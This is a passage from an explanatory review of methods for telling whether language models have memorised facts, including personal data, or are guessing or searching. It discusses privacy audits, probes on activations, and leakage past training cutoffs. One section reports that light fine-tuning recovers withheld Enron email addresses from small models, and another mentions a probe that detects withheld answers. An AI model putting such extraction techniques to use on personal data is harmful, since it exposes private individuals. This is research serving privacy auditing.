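Two of these are based on eight and three people, respectively. Almost anyone would guess zero for the number of people killed. Most of the other traits have few possible values or can be partly guessed from a name. The sample was also 62% male and 89% white, so always guessing "male" would have been right for most participants.

### Recall or guesswork

GPT-4o did badly on facts that were often online but hard to guess. It got 2 of 30 occupations right, although 25 of those 30 participants said theirs could be found online. It got 39 of 54 eye colours right, even though only 18 of those 54 participants said theirs was online. If GPT-4o had mainly been recalling web pages about these people, occupation should have been easier than eye colour.

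The results by type of name also support this. Accuracy was 50.3% among participants who thought their name revealed their national or cultural background, and 28.4% among those who thought it did not. Accuracy was no higher for rare names (45.6%) than for common ones (50.0%), although a rare name should make it easier to pick out the right person.

Staufer and Morehouse also have evidence for stored knowledge. GPT-4o was right for 60.8% of the facts that participants had seen or put online and for 32.2% of the rest. But the two groups contain different attributes. Sex or gender makes up about a fifth of the online group, while the other group includes most of the answers about height, none of which were right. Going by the published counts, leaving out sex or gender narrows the gap to about 20 points. Some of the remaining gap may be due to recall, but only a comparison within each attribute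 could show how much.

Their strongest case is the date of birth, because a name allows only a rough guess at the decade. For famous people, 83% of GPT-4o's answers matched. The exact figure is doubtful because the same results list a recall of zero, which the published definitions don't allow with so many matches. Still, GPT-4o did far worse on ordinary participants, getting 2 of their 44 birth dates right. The method can evidently detect stored facts about famous people, and it found few about the participants.

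#### The two-character hint

The hint may explain much of the success on physical traits. For eye colour, the tool sends "bl" when a participant enters "blue" and "br" when they enter "brown". For sex or gender, "ma" or "fe" nearly determines the answer.

Staufer and Morehouse argue that GPT-4o was not just naming the most common trait, because it also did well on less common ones such as blue eyes. That would be a good test without the hint, but the hint lets a model that knows nothing about someone complete "bl" as "blue" and "br" as "brown".

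The random letter pairs were meant to compete with the true hint, but if the answers to 100 random prompts scatter over many values, the five prompts with the true hint can be enough to make the true value the top answer. In Staufer and Morehouse's check on Llama 3.1 8B, the hint method counted 53.5% of statements about well-known people as memorised with 20 random pairs, and 53.0% with none. They take this as a sign that 20 pairs are enough, but it also suggests that the false hints hardly competed with the true ones.

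The same check compared the hint method with the original WikiMem scoring. For sex or gender, WikiMem counted 5.6% of statements as memorised and the hint method counted 53.9%. Staufer had attributed the low figure to safety training. A simpler explanation is that WikiMem subtracts much of what can be guessed from a first name, while the hint method gives the model part of the answer.

Across all five properties, 1,598 of the 5,478 statements were classified as memorised by both methods. Chance alone would have produced an overlap of about 1,390. An LMP2 result is therefore not a close substitute for a WikiMem score, at least on this small model.

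Hints don't always give the answer away. Llama 3.1 8B failed on almost half of the statements even when given only true hints, and GPT-4o got 6 of 15 blood types right, although two characters are the whole answer for a type such as A+. But other work also shows that a prompt can contribute a lot. In *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that apparent recall of email addresses and phone numbers nearly vanished when the prompt shared little text with the answer, though they tested small, older models.

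#### Confidence and base rates

A high confidence score is not good evidence that a doubtful answer is right. For the net worth of famous people, GPT-4o's average confidence was 0.85, but only 1% of its answers were right. For handedness, the figures were 0.73 and 13%, and several models kept answering "ambidextrous". The score measures how consistently a model gives the same answer, and a model may also do that because it is falling back on a default.

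LMP2 corrects for base rates by comparing each answer with the one the model gives for the subject "Person". However, the published ranking formula gives a weight of 0.95 to how often the model returned a value and 0.05 to the value's corrected score. An answer the model gives for everybody can therefore still rank first.

#### Invented names

Staufer and Morehouse tried to make sure their invented names belonged to nobody. They combined common first names and surnames from different countries, altered the vowels, and searched Google for every version. If Google suggested a correction for any version, they dropped the name.

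Models were mostly less confident about invented people than about famous ones. GPT-4o's confidence peaked near 1 for famous people and at about 0.2–0.3 for invented ones. The models therefore treat the two groups differently, but the comparison can't measure how many correct answers come from guessing, because an invented person has no true eye colour or native language to check answers against.

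The invented names also control poorly for what a model can guess from a name alone. A Japanese first name with a Swedish surname gives conflicting clues about language and citizenship, whereas most real names give consistent ones. A model could therefore be less sure about the invented names even if it had stored nothing about the real people.

Staufer and Morehouse acknowledge that their correction can't distinguish answers based on training data about one individual from answers based on regularities across many similar people. They reply that what matters to the person is that the model keeps attaching the claim to their name. That is a fair reason to audit what models say about people, but it doesn't establish what the model knows about them.

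### A stronger control

As a control, an evaluator can ask the model about another name that suggests the same sex, country and generation as the real person's name. The control name has no true value of its own, so the evaluator marks the model's answer against the real person's value.

In this example with invented numbers, an evaluator asks a model for the eye colours of 100 people, and it gets 70 right. The evaluator then replaces each name with a matched one and changes nothing else. If Ingrid has blue eyes, for instance, the evaluator substitutes another Norwegian woman's name, keeps any hint, and still counts "blue" as correct. The model now gets 62 right. Finally, the evaluator replaces each name with "this person", and the model gets 45 right.

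| Subject of the question | Correct | What could produce the correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| "This person" | 45% | base rate and hint |
| Matched other names | 62% | base rate, hint and name cues |
| Real names | 70% | all of these, plus knowledge of the individual |

Correcting only for the base rate would credit the model with 70 − 45 = 25 points of knowledge. The matched names show that 17 of those points come from the kind of name, so the remaining 8 suggest knowledge of the individual.

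Eight points of accuracy doesn't mean that the model knows the eye colour of eight people. If it knows some people's eye colours, it would have guessed many of those correctly anyway. Suppose that it always answers correctly when it knows and is right 62% of the time when it guesses. The share of people it knows, k, then satisfies:

0.70 = k + (1 − k) × 0.62

This gives k = 0.08 ÷ 0.38, or about 21%. The calculation assumes that the people the model knows are no easier to guess than the rest, so the evaluator should report the 8 points first and treat the 21% as an estimate.

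With 100 people, the 8-point difference could also be chance. If the model gets 14 people's eye colours right only under their own names and 6 only under the matched names, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −1 to 17 points. With 1,000 people and the same proportions, it would run from about 5 to 11. Only 54 participants in the LMP2 study chose eye colour, too few to detect an effect of this size even with matched names.

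Control names also have to be matched carefully. A control name that belongs to a celebrity brings in facts about the celebrity, and one that differs from the real name by a letter may bring in facts about the real person. Averaging the results from several controls for each person reduces the effect of a bad match. Many real people also share a name, and a model may attach a namesake's details to the person being audited. Adding Ingrid's town and employer would help identify her, but it also gives the model more to guess from, so the questions about the control names have to include the same details.

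### Erasing a fact and removing a page

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to have their personal data erased under some conditions. In LMP2's second user study, 72% of participants said they would want language models to erase or correct personal data about them. Which method of erasure or correction would work depends on where the model's answer comes from.

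If the model finds the fact by searching, the remedy is to take down the web page or have a search engine stop listing it. Google receives about 47,000 requests a month to remove pages from its results, according to figures cited by Staufer. It can fulfill a request by changing an entry in its index.

If the fact is in the weights, removing the page doesn't help, and there is no single entry to delete. Training a new model without the data is very expensive. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) describes methods for removing facts from an existing model, known as machine unlearning, as still largely unexplored and not ready for use. A company can block certain answers with an output filter, but the fact stays in the model.

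If the model guesses from the name, it may contain no facts about the individual. A model could still guess that Ingrid Halvorsen speaks Norwegian even if every web page about her and every trace of her in the training data were deleted.

The law is unsettled too. Staufer reports that the data protection authorities of Hamburg and Denmark argue that model weights do not contain personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which advises on the GDPR across the EU, says that a model trained on personal data can't always count as anonymous. Staufer and Morehouse recommend treating any consistent answer about an identifiable person as personal data, whether it is right or wrong. They would limit the rights to correction and erasure when the model has inferred the answer, and grant no such rights over inconsistent guesses. They test consistency with LMP2's confidence figure, which can be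 high for a default answer the model gives about almost everyone.

Matched names would also help to check whether an erasure has worked. In the invented example, a model that had completely lost the 100 people's eye colours would still get about 62% of them right, so a correct answer about one person after an erasure doesn't show that the erasure failed. The evaluator should check whether accuracy for the real names has fallen to the level for the matched names.

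## Evidence from training data and from inside the model

A closed-book test shows only what a model writes. If the developer has published the training data, an evaluator can also check whether the model could have learned a given fact from it. If the weights are public, the evaluator can examine the numbers the model computes while processing a question. Outsiders can do neither with the leading commercial models, so most of this evidence comes from small open ones.

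### Searching for the fact

To find out where the model's answer "Norway" came from, the evaluator searches the training data for Halvorsen Marine Pumps and counts the passages that give the firm's location. Repeating this for many firms shows whether the model answers more accurately when the data contains more such passages. If no passage mentions Halvorsen, a correct answer was probably a guess from the name.

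Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026), in *NanoKnow*, did this for nanochat, a family of small models trained on a public collection of educational web pages called FineWeb-Edu. They took 3,610 questions from Natural Questions, which people had typed into Google, and 10,570 from SQuAD, which are about Wikipedia passages. Each question went through three steps:

1. A keyword search returned the 100 best matches among 97.2 million documents.
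2. A program kept the documents that contained the answer word for word.
3. A language model, Qwen3-8B, read the 256 words on either side of the match and judged whether they answered the question.

The third and last step removes coincidental matches. For example, one question was about who won a women's basketball championship. The answer is South Carolina, but the search found a page that only mentioned another team's loss to South Carolina. This step lowered the share of Natural Questions items with a matching document from 73.9% to 66.2%, and the share for SQuAD from 78.9% to 70.9%.

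The researchers then asked the models the questions whose answers were in the training data, first closed-book and then with a passage from that data that contained the answer.

| Model size (parameters) | Natural Questions, closed-book | Natural Questions, with passage | SQuAD, closed-book | SQuAD, with passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 561 million | about 1% | about 2% | 1% or less | 1–2% |
| 1.9 billion | 22–23% | 48–49% | 17% | 54–55% |
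| 2.2 billion | 27–28% | 52–53% | 21–23% | 57–59% |

For the two larger sizes, closed-book accuracy was more than twice as high for answers found in more than 50 documents as for answers found in one to five. The search returned only 100 documents, so the counts don't separate common answers from extremely common ones.

The smallest models showed no such rise. Gu and colleagues suggest that these models lack the capacity to memorise. But the models also failed on about 98% of the questions when given a passage containing the answer, so their closed-book scores are weak evidence about memory. Even the larger models got only about half of the questions right with the passage, so some of their closed-book failures were probably not failures of memory either.

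Gu and colleagues checked their search by giving a 1.9-billion-parameter model the questions whose answers the search had not found. The model got 0.8% of the Natural Questions items and 1.5% of the SQuAD items exactly right, compared with 19.6% and 11.4% when the answer was in the data. These low scores are good evidence that the model rarely guesses correctly, but weaker evidence that the answers were absent from the data, because the model fails most questions even when the answer is there. If the search had missed the answers to 13% of these SQuAD questions, and the model had got 11.4% of those right and none of the others, it would also have scored about 1.5%.

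### Popularity as a substitute for counting

When a model's training data is private, researchers often use an entity's popularity to estimate how often it appears in that data. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) introduced PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions covering 16 kinds of fact, and measured popularity by monthly views of the entity's Wikipedia page. GPT-3, one of the strongest models of the time, answered 35% of the questions correctly without retrieval. Accuracy rose with page views for almost every kind of fact, and this correlation was stronger for larger models.

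Larger models did better mainly on popular entities. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular ones, GPT-3 scored 19% and the much smaller GPT-Neo 20B scored 16%. The paper concluded that larger models would still know few obscure facts. That prediction now looks wrong, at least for subjects with a Wikipedia page. By WikiProfile's more lenient test, GPT-5 had encoded most of the facts from even the least-viewed pages.

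When asked for an entity's country in PopQA, models did well regardless of the entity's popularity, which *When Not to Trust Language Models* attributes to guessing from names. For facts that are hard to guess, such as a film's director, accuracy was lower but rose clearly with page views. Equal accuracy on famous and obscure firms is therefore a reason to suspect that a model is guessing.

### Why a fact in the data may not be known

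In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) tested whether models can reproduce personal details known to be in their training data. They used Pythia, a family of open models trained on a text collection called the Pile. After checking 1,750 automatic detections from the Pile by hand, they had 483 genuine email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses. They gave each model up to 80 tokens of the text just before each detail and let it continue with its most probable words.

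The 6.9-billion-parameter model reproduced 13.6% of the details exactly, and the smallest model, with 160 million parameters, reproduced 2.7%. The larger model reproduced about 20% of email addresses, 14% of IP addresses and 3–5% of phone numbers.

These rates don't measure how much the models had stored. A different prompt or repeated sampling might have produced some of the other 86%. But an email address often contains its owner's name, which the preceding text may supply, so the models may have reconstructed some of the 13.6% in the way that Luo and colleagues' results point to. A phone number is harder to work out from the surrounding text, which may be one reason the models reproduced so few.

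Some researchers define a model's knowledge by what its training data contains. Kusuma, Qorib and Ng (2026), in *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need*, count a question as answerable if a document in Pythia's training data gives the answer. They compare this with an earlier rule, under which a question is beyond a model's knowledge unless the model gets it right every time. By their count, the training data contained answers to 94.7% of the questions that were unanswerable under the earlier rule.

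The earlier rule clearly fails to separate unreliable answers from missing information. But answerable questions make up the same share of the whole test set, 10,672 out of 11,266, so the figure mostly reflects how many trivia answers the Pile contains and is weak evidence of whether Pythia stored them. The figure may also be too high, because Kusuma and colleagues had a language model judge up to 110 documents per question and counted the question as answerable after a single "yes". In a check on 700 examples, the judge agreed with human annotators 82.8% of the time, so some questions were probably counted because of one wrong verdict.

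### Why a failed search doesn't prove absence

An evaluator who searches for the exact terms "Halvorsen Marine Pumps" and "Norway" would miss pages that give Halvorsen's location in other words. One page might call the firm "the Bergen pump maker", and another might be in Norwegian and use "Norge".

*LMEnt* deals with this by labelling every mention of an entity in the English Wikipedia. The labels come from Wikipedia's own links, software that matches names to entities, and software that works out what phrases such as "the team" refer to. The last of these was the only source for at least 80 million of the 400 million mentions. With the labels, a search for the Buffalo Bills can find passages where they are called only "the team" and leave out those where "Buffalo" means the city. This search beat exact-text methods on 66–80% of entities, depending on the method. More than 97% of its results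 were relevant, while text search fell as low as 27% as it returned more passages.

The labelling took five days on eight high-end processors for a collection about 0.09% of the size of the training data for OLMo 2, an open model. At that rate, labelling OLMo 2's training data would take roughly 44,000 processor-days. An evaluator with one firm to check would do better to search for its other names, its products and its founders as well as its usual name.

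Exact matching can miss many test questions that appear in training data in different words. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the training data of a later version, Olmo 3, for these reworded duplicates. They turned each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, found the training items closest to each test problem, and had a language model judge the matches. They found at least one duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of simple programming exercises, and for 76% of those in CodeForces, a set of competition problems.

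Standard filters caught few of these duplicates. The best single filter removed 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates, and all the filters together removed 10.9%, compared with 0.6% for MBPP. The broad definition of a duplicate included any training item that supplied the method for solving the problem, and many programmers will have written the short functions that MBPP requires. The percentages don't carry over to entities, because a fact about a firm is more specific than a programming method, but the filters would also miss reworded facts about entities.

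Spiesberger and colleagues searched all the data from the later stages of training but only a random 1% of the much larger first stage. Their search was enough to show that duplicates are widespread, but a 1% sample would be of little use for finding mentions of Halvorsen. If five pages in the first-stage data mention the firm, the sample has about a 5% chance of containing any of them.

### Reading the model's activations

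A model's activations are the numbers it computes as it processes a text. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict something from those numbers, such as whether the model knows an entity.

In *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, Gottesman and Geva (2024) built a probe called KEEN that needs only the entity's name. They gave the model the words "This document describes" followed by the name, and recorded the activations at the name's last token in three layers about three quarters of the way through the network. They trained the probe to predict the share of correct answers the model would give to about five questions on the entity.

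The KEEN probe's predictions for entities it had not seen correlated with the model's accuracy at 0.58–0.68 across six models. Wikipedia page views correlated with accuracy at 0.32 at most. Training one model further on Wikipedia articles about certain entities raised KEEN's scores for those entities, as it should if the probe tracks knowledge.

Even a correlation of 0.68 accounts for less than half of the variation between entities. KEEN also learns from the model's answers, some of which may be guesses, and the probe could be detecting from a name's activations that the name looks Norwegian and that questions about its owner will be easy. The probe saves time because it can pick out entities that a model probably knows little about without anyone writing questions on each one, but an auditor can't use it to check whether the model has stored a particular address.

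Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for signs of recognition inside Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. They used sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They counted a player, film, city or song as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. Some features were active almost only for one group. One "unknown" feature, for example, responded to "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". The researchers acknowledge that their labels could be wrong when a model guessed or failed to recall something it knew.

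Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the smallest Gemma 2 model decline to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unfamiliar entities, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the "known" feature made it invent facts about a made-up player, Wilson Brown. The features therefore influence whether the model answers, which a correlation alone couldn't have shown. In an audit, a model may refuse a question because it didn't recognize the name, and a misspelling could be enough to cause this.

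### Hidden knowledge

A probe would reveal more if it could pick out a correct answer that the model doesn't give. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, tested this on about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers from the model and added the correct one if it was missing. They then paired every correct answer with every wrong one and computed

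K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher ÷ all pairs

They calculated K using scores from the model's outputs, such as the probability that it produces an answer or calls the answer true, and using scores from a probe on its activations. By their definition, the model has hidden knowledge if the probe's K is clearly higher than any K from the outputs.

One question was who makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine also called the B58. The candidates included two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. Ranking the answers by the model's probability of producing them put three pairs in the right order, so K was 3/8. K was 5/8 when the model was asked whether each answer was true, and 8/8 with the probe.

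On average, the probe's K was 40% higher than the best K from the outputs, though the gap ranged from 14% for Llama 3 8B to 57% for Gemma 2 9B. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Repeating the question, however many times, is unlikely to bring out such a fact. However, choosing the sampled answer that the probe ranked highest raised accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%.

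The probe tests recognition, because someone has to supply the correct answer. It suits a privacy audit, since the person concerned knows her own address and the auditor can mix it with plausible false ones. The auditor would still need matched names as a control.

#### Later challenges to probes

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that activations mainly show whether a model is recalling something about the subject, which may be wrong. For example, a model may say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because the two names so often appear together. To identify such errors, they blocked the flow of information from the subject's name and measured how much the model's output changed. Existing detection methods had an AUROC of 0.86–0.93 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) when separating correct answers from errors that hardly depended on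 the name, but only 0.48–0.69 for errors that depended strongly on it.

Such errors were most common for popular subjects, where they made up 14% of answers. A probe that classifies Halvorsen as familiar could therefore be detecting the firm's link with its biggest customer's country. The criticism applies less directly to *Inside-Out*, whose probe chooses between answers about the same subject, but a strong false association could cause errors there too.

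Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, ask how much of the supposedly hidden information requires access to activations. They gave a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, 1,200 conclusions and asked whether each followed from a set of premises. Half did, but the model answered "yes" every time. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with a score of 0.96, on the same scale from 0.5 to 1. But how strongly the model favoured "yes" over "no" already separated them with a score of 0.89. Requiring a stronger preference before counting an answer as "yes" raised accuracy from 50% to 81% without a probe. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the probe's advantage over this measure of preference shrank to 0.008.

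This doesn't explain the gap in *Inside-Out*, because a general lean towards "yes" raises the scores of all the candidate answers equally, and K depends only on their order. The tasks also differ, since a logic puzzle supplies its premises, while a question about a spouse requires a stored fact. But Villuri and colleagues found that when models wrote free-form answers, a simple classifier using visible features such as length and completeness matched or beat their probes. Evaluators should therefore show that a probe beats both the model's output probabilities and a classifier that uses only the text.

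### Facts that return after fine-tuning

*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) reports that a probe still recognised the correct answer when a model withheld it, but not after a procedure to remove the knowledge. Fine-tuning, or training a finished model a little further, offers another way to tell whether a model is withholding knowledge or no longer has it.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sleeping Secrets*, studied models that had learned pairs of names and email addresses from the archived emails of Enron, a failed energy company. After further training on unrelated text, the models gave fewer of the addresses, and one of them, GPT-2 Medium, could supply 42 of 100 target addresses. Light fine-tuning with no genuine private records raised this to 63. In another run, the fine-tuning data included none of the people in the test or their addresses, and the number still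 rose to about 57.

The researchers then applied the changes from the first run to a matched model that had never seen the 100 pairs. It got 13 right both before and after, presumably because some Enron addresses are easy to guess from a name. Fine-tuning had therefore done more than make the first model better at guessing. The earlier training had left something in that model's weights that no longer appeared in its answers, although Li and colleagues do not claim that each address had survived intact.

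Across six small open models, fine-tuning recovered 6 to 21 more addresses per 100. The gain shrank sharply when the researchers paired names with random answers, so the method may depend on patterns like those in company email addresses. It also nearly disappeared when they had first used a procedure designed to remove the facts. Recovery rose only from 71.0% to 71.3% after a moderate version of the procedure and stayed at 32.0% after a stronger one. Deliberate removal was incomplete, but fine-tuning undid it less than it undid the effects of ordinary further training.

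## New, invented and disguised entities

To measure how well a model searches or reads, separately from what it remembers, an evaluator needs questions that the model can't answer from its weights. Proving that a fact is missing from the weights is harder than using facts newer than the training data, making up fictional entities, or removing a real entity's name from a document before the model reads it. In practice, stored knowledge often still affects the model's answers.

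### Facts from the last 90 days

*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) is a set of 335 web-research questions from May 2026. Each depends on at least one fact published in the preceding 90 days. The researchers took candidate events from six databases of world news, films, video games, software vulnerabilities, sports matches and earthquakes. They dropped any event whose main facts were available in older sources, and any fact that might still change, such as a film's total takings.

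They also dropped famous events, because they believe major news can reach a model's weights within days through further training. They counted a film as more obscure if it had few votes in the database and no box-office revenue. For news, a language model rated how famous and important each story was, and the filters reduced the articles from about 459,000 to about 1,000.

Paid annotators then wrote the questions. To qualify, each had to solve at least two of ten BrowseComp questions using only web search. One question describes a film by its theme, the search for a home, and by its two production companies, one of which is named after a budgeting method from the 1970s. The answer is *Where do I go from Here?*, an eight-minute documentary released in March 2026.

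Other people checked every question by following the evidence from page to page, testing whether any other answer fitted, and looking for older pages that could replace the recent ones. Three more annotators tried to solve each question, and the researchers discarded it if any of them succeeded within 30 minutes.

Every model scored below 2% without search. With search, the eleven models scored between 28.0% and 43.2%, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. The paper's abstract gives the drop from BrowseComp as roughly 25 to 40 points, but the drops in its detailed results range from 13.8 points for DeepSeek v3.2 to 35.8 for Seed 2.0, with an average of about 29.

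#### Recency, obscurity or difficulty

The researchers' explanation is that a model can often guess a BrowseComp answer from memory and search only to confirm it, which it can't do with the new questions. To check whether the new questions were simply harder, they had a separate group of people try questions from both sets, using only web search and spending at least two hours on a question before giving up. These people solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the new ones, and took about as long on each set.

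That is good evidence that the two sets are equally hard for people, but weaker evidence that they are equally hard for models. All the models used the same search service, which may cover new and obscure pages less well than old ones, and people may be better at working around such gaps.

Lost knowledge probably accounts for part of the fall in scores, but something else must have contributed. If it were the only cause, the models that could answer the most BrowseComp questions without search should have fallen furthest. MiniMax M2.5 could answer 44.5% of them without search in four attempts, and GLM 5.1 could answer 23.3%, but their scores with search fell by 32 and 34 points respectively.

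The results can't separate recency from obscurity, because every question passed both filters. Separating them would take two more sets of questions, one about well-known recent events and one about obscure events from years ago. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 had encoded 91% of the facts from little-viewed Wikipedia pages, which suggests that obscurity alone would not have pushed closed-book scores below 2%. But many of the films and matches in LiveBrowseComp are probably more obscure than anything on Wikipedia.

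The low closed-book scores will also go out of date. Claude Opus 5, with its May 2026 cutoff, may have learned some of these facts in training. An evaluator who uses the questions on a newer model should first run them again without search.

### Why a stated cutoff is a weak boundary

Choosing facts from after a model's cutoff works only if the stated cutoff is accurate. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that developers publish the date to warn users about stale answers, not to guarantee that the training data contains nothing later. Some models know about events from a few months after their stated cutoff. Some developers, such as Mistral, publish no date at all. The model's release date is a safer limit because the weights of a released version rarely change. However, the developer can add newer facts to the system prompt.

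Researchers can also misplace a model's knowledge cutoff. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the cutoff of DeepSeek-V3.2 as December 2024 in one place and January 2025 in another. It also classes a question about whether Israel and Lebanon would have a ceasefire by January 1, 2025 as later than every model's cutoff. But a Gemini model's reasoning on that question cited a report from November 25, 2024 that a deal was close.

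#### Comparing scores before and after the cutoff

Many studies of training cutoffs use forecasting questions. In a backtest, an evaluator asks a model to predict a past event as if it had not happened yet, so a model that learned the outcome in training has an unfair advantage. Evaluators usually check for this by comparing the model's scores on events before and after its cutoff. Higher scores before the cutoff look like leakage.

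Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that this check can mislead even when the date is right. The training data of a model with a June 2025 cutoff covers the state of the shipping industry just before July 2025 much better than its state just before March 2026, so the model should make better forecasts for July without having learned any outcomes. They scored five leading models only on questions settled at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, and split those questions by date. Four of the five did significantly better on the earlier half, although they could not have memorised the outcomes in either half.

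Their remedy is to compare the model with a control model that can't have learned any of the outcomes. In this invented example, the tested model has a cutoff of June 2025, both possible controls have cutoffs before 2025, and the questions are all yes/no questions about events in 2025.

| Model | Correct, January–June | Correct, July–December | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested model | 70% | 58% | 12 points |
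| Matched control | 60% | 51% | 9 points |
| Weak control | 52% | 50% | 2 points |

The matched control lost 9 points without any leakage, because its background knowledge went stale or the later questions were harder. The estimate of leakage is the difference between the two falls:

(70 − 58) − (60 − 51) = 3 points

This design is called difference-in-differences. The control can be less accurate overall, but the design requires that without leakage both models' accuracy would fall by the same amount. The weak control breaks that condition because it is barely better than a coin toss and has little accuracy to lose, so using it would raise the estimate to 10 points.

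Zhang and Stadie applied the design to five models whose scores were higher on the earlier questions. As the control they used GPT-5, which they chose under rules set in advance. None of the adjusted estimates was significantly above zero. When they replaced GPT-5 with the much weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, the estimate for their main model, Qwen3.5-35B, rose to 0.055. These estimates are in units of the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not).

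These results don't show that the models were free of leakage. The tests could reliably detect only effects larger than about 0.05 to 0.10. Qwen3.5's developer gives its cutoff only as 2026, so the model may have learned outcomes on both sides of the July 2025 dividing line. Equal leakage on both sides would cancel out. In a separate test, Zhang and Stadie compared GPT-5.5 with forecasts that two earlier GPT-5 models had made before the events. GPT-5.5's relative score dropped by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff, which suggests leakage, though only 60 of the questions came from before that date.

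Even partial memory of an outcome can improve a forecast's score a lot. Suppose a forecast made without any such memory gives an event a 40% chance, and the event happens. The Brier score is (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36, where lower is better. If a half-remembered news story moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, the score falls by three quarters, to 0.09. In general, if leakage moves a forecast a fraction w of the way to the truth, it reduces the Brier score by a fraction w(2 − w).

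Zhang and Stadie tested their methods on leakage of known size by training two copies of one model on news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions, along with other text. The training material was the same for both copies, except that only one copy's documents stated the outcomes. That copy's Brier score was better than the other's by about 0.01 after one document per question and by 0.063 after 64. Because the copies differed only in this way, the result is stronger evidence that leakage raises scores than any comparison of commercial models.

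Asking about events that nobody could have foreseen also avoids the need for a control model. *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models* takes this approach and reports signs of leakage when models predicted companies' risk factors from earnings calls and election winners from candidates' biographies. The method depends on the evaluator being right that the event was unpredictable.

### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

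Using old questions and telling the model to ignore everything after a certain date would take much less work. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tested this with GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B. The instruction worked about 82.5% of the time when a question asked directly about something that had changed since the date, such as who was president, but only 19.2% of the time when a later event had affected the answer without appearing in the question. For example, a model told to ignore everything after 2018 should say that the Tokyo Olympics will take place in 2020, because the pandemic that delayed them to 2021 came after the cutoff.

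Models trained to reason did better on these indirect questions. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded about 71% of the time and OpenAI's o3 about half the time. But a model can work out what someone in 2018 would have said about the Olympics while still knowing what happened. This ability is enough for a question with an obvious expected answer, but it helps much less with a forecast, where the model has to choose a probability without being influenced by the outcome.

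The results from Li and colleagues fit this explanation. They gave nine models questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website, and told them to use only what was known before January 1, 2023. The instruction closed 48% of the gap between the models' scores on events from before and after their cutoffs. It closed 91% of the gap for business questions but only 33% for politics, perhaps because elections and wars receive more coverage. The remaining gap was larger for models trained to reason (0.086) than for the others (0.064). An evaluator who read only the reasoning models' explanations would have missed the problem, because 98.8% of them mentioned nothing from after the imposed date.

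This is a before-and-after comparison, so some of the gap could come from stale background knowledge. Human forecasters on Metaculus found the two groups of questions almost equally hard, with Brier scores of 0.232 and 0.243, while the models averaged 0.11 and 0.24. But unlike the models, the human forecasters could read current news in both periods.

A better check in the same paper compares two models on events from the last quarter of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, which has the later cutoff, scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204, where lower is better. On questions later than both cutoffs, DeepSeek did slightly worse, at 0.23 against 0.21, so its lead on the 2024 events was not simply due to better forecasting. However, its later cutoff would have given it more background on late 2024 as well as the outcomes.

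*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (Zhang, Chen and Stadie, 2026) examines what the models wrote instead of comparing their scores. The software splits a model's explanation into separate claims, checks when each became public, and reruns the model with different subsets of the claims to see how much each affects the prediction. It then calculates the share of the influential reasoning that became public after the permitted date.

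With only a date instruction, this share was 5.2% for Qwen3.5-35B, 2.7% for Kimi-K2.5 and 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4 on questions settled before their cutoffs. On questions settled after their cutoffs, where the models could not have learned the outcomes, it was 0.2–0.6%, and most of these cases were invented claims that happened to carry later dates. All three models therefore used some later knowledge despite the instruction.

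The shares were much higher in three narrower tasks, which Zhang and colleagues ran only on Qwen3.5-35B. They also had the model check its own reasoning for later information and correct it. Each task has its own scoring formula, and higher scores are better.

| Task | Later knowledge, date instruction only | Score, date instruction only | Score after self-review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking shares, December 2019 to June 2020 | 26.0% | 0.704 | 0.602 |
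| Predicting NBA players' salaries | 58.5% | 0.635 | 0.555 |
| Predicting US Supreme Court rulings | 11.7% | 0.815 | 0.813 |

A score of 0.5 on the share rankings means no relation to the true order. The model had to rank companies as of December 1, 2019, before the public knew of COVID-19, so much of its success probably came from information about the pandemic. Court rulings depend more on older precedents, and the review made almost no difference for them.

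Zhang and colleagues did not run the models without a date limit, so their results don't show how much the instruction helped. The percentages also cover only what a model wrote down. Given how clean the explanations in Li and colleagues' study looked, the 1.0% figure for Claude Sonnet 4 is weak evidence that its forecasts were free of later knowledge.

### Fictional entities with supplied documents

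A model's training cutoff doesn't matter for a fictional company, because no training text describes it. The evaluator writes a few pages about the company, gives them to the model and asks a question about it. If the answer is hard to guess, a correct response must have come from those pages.

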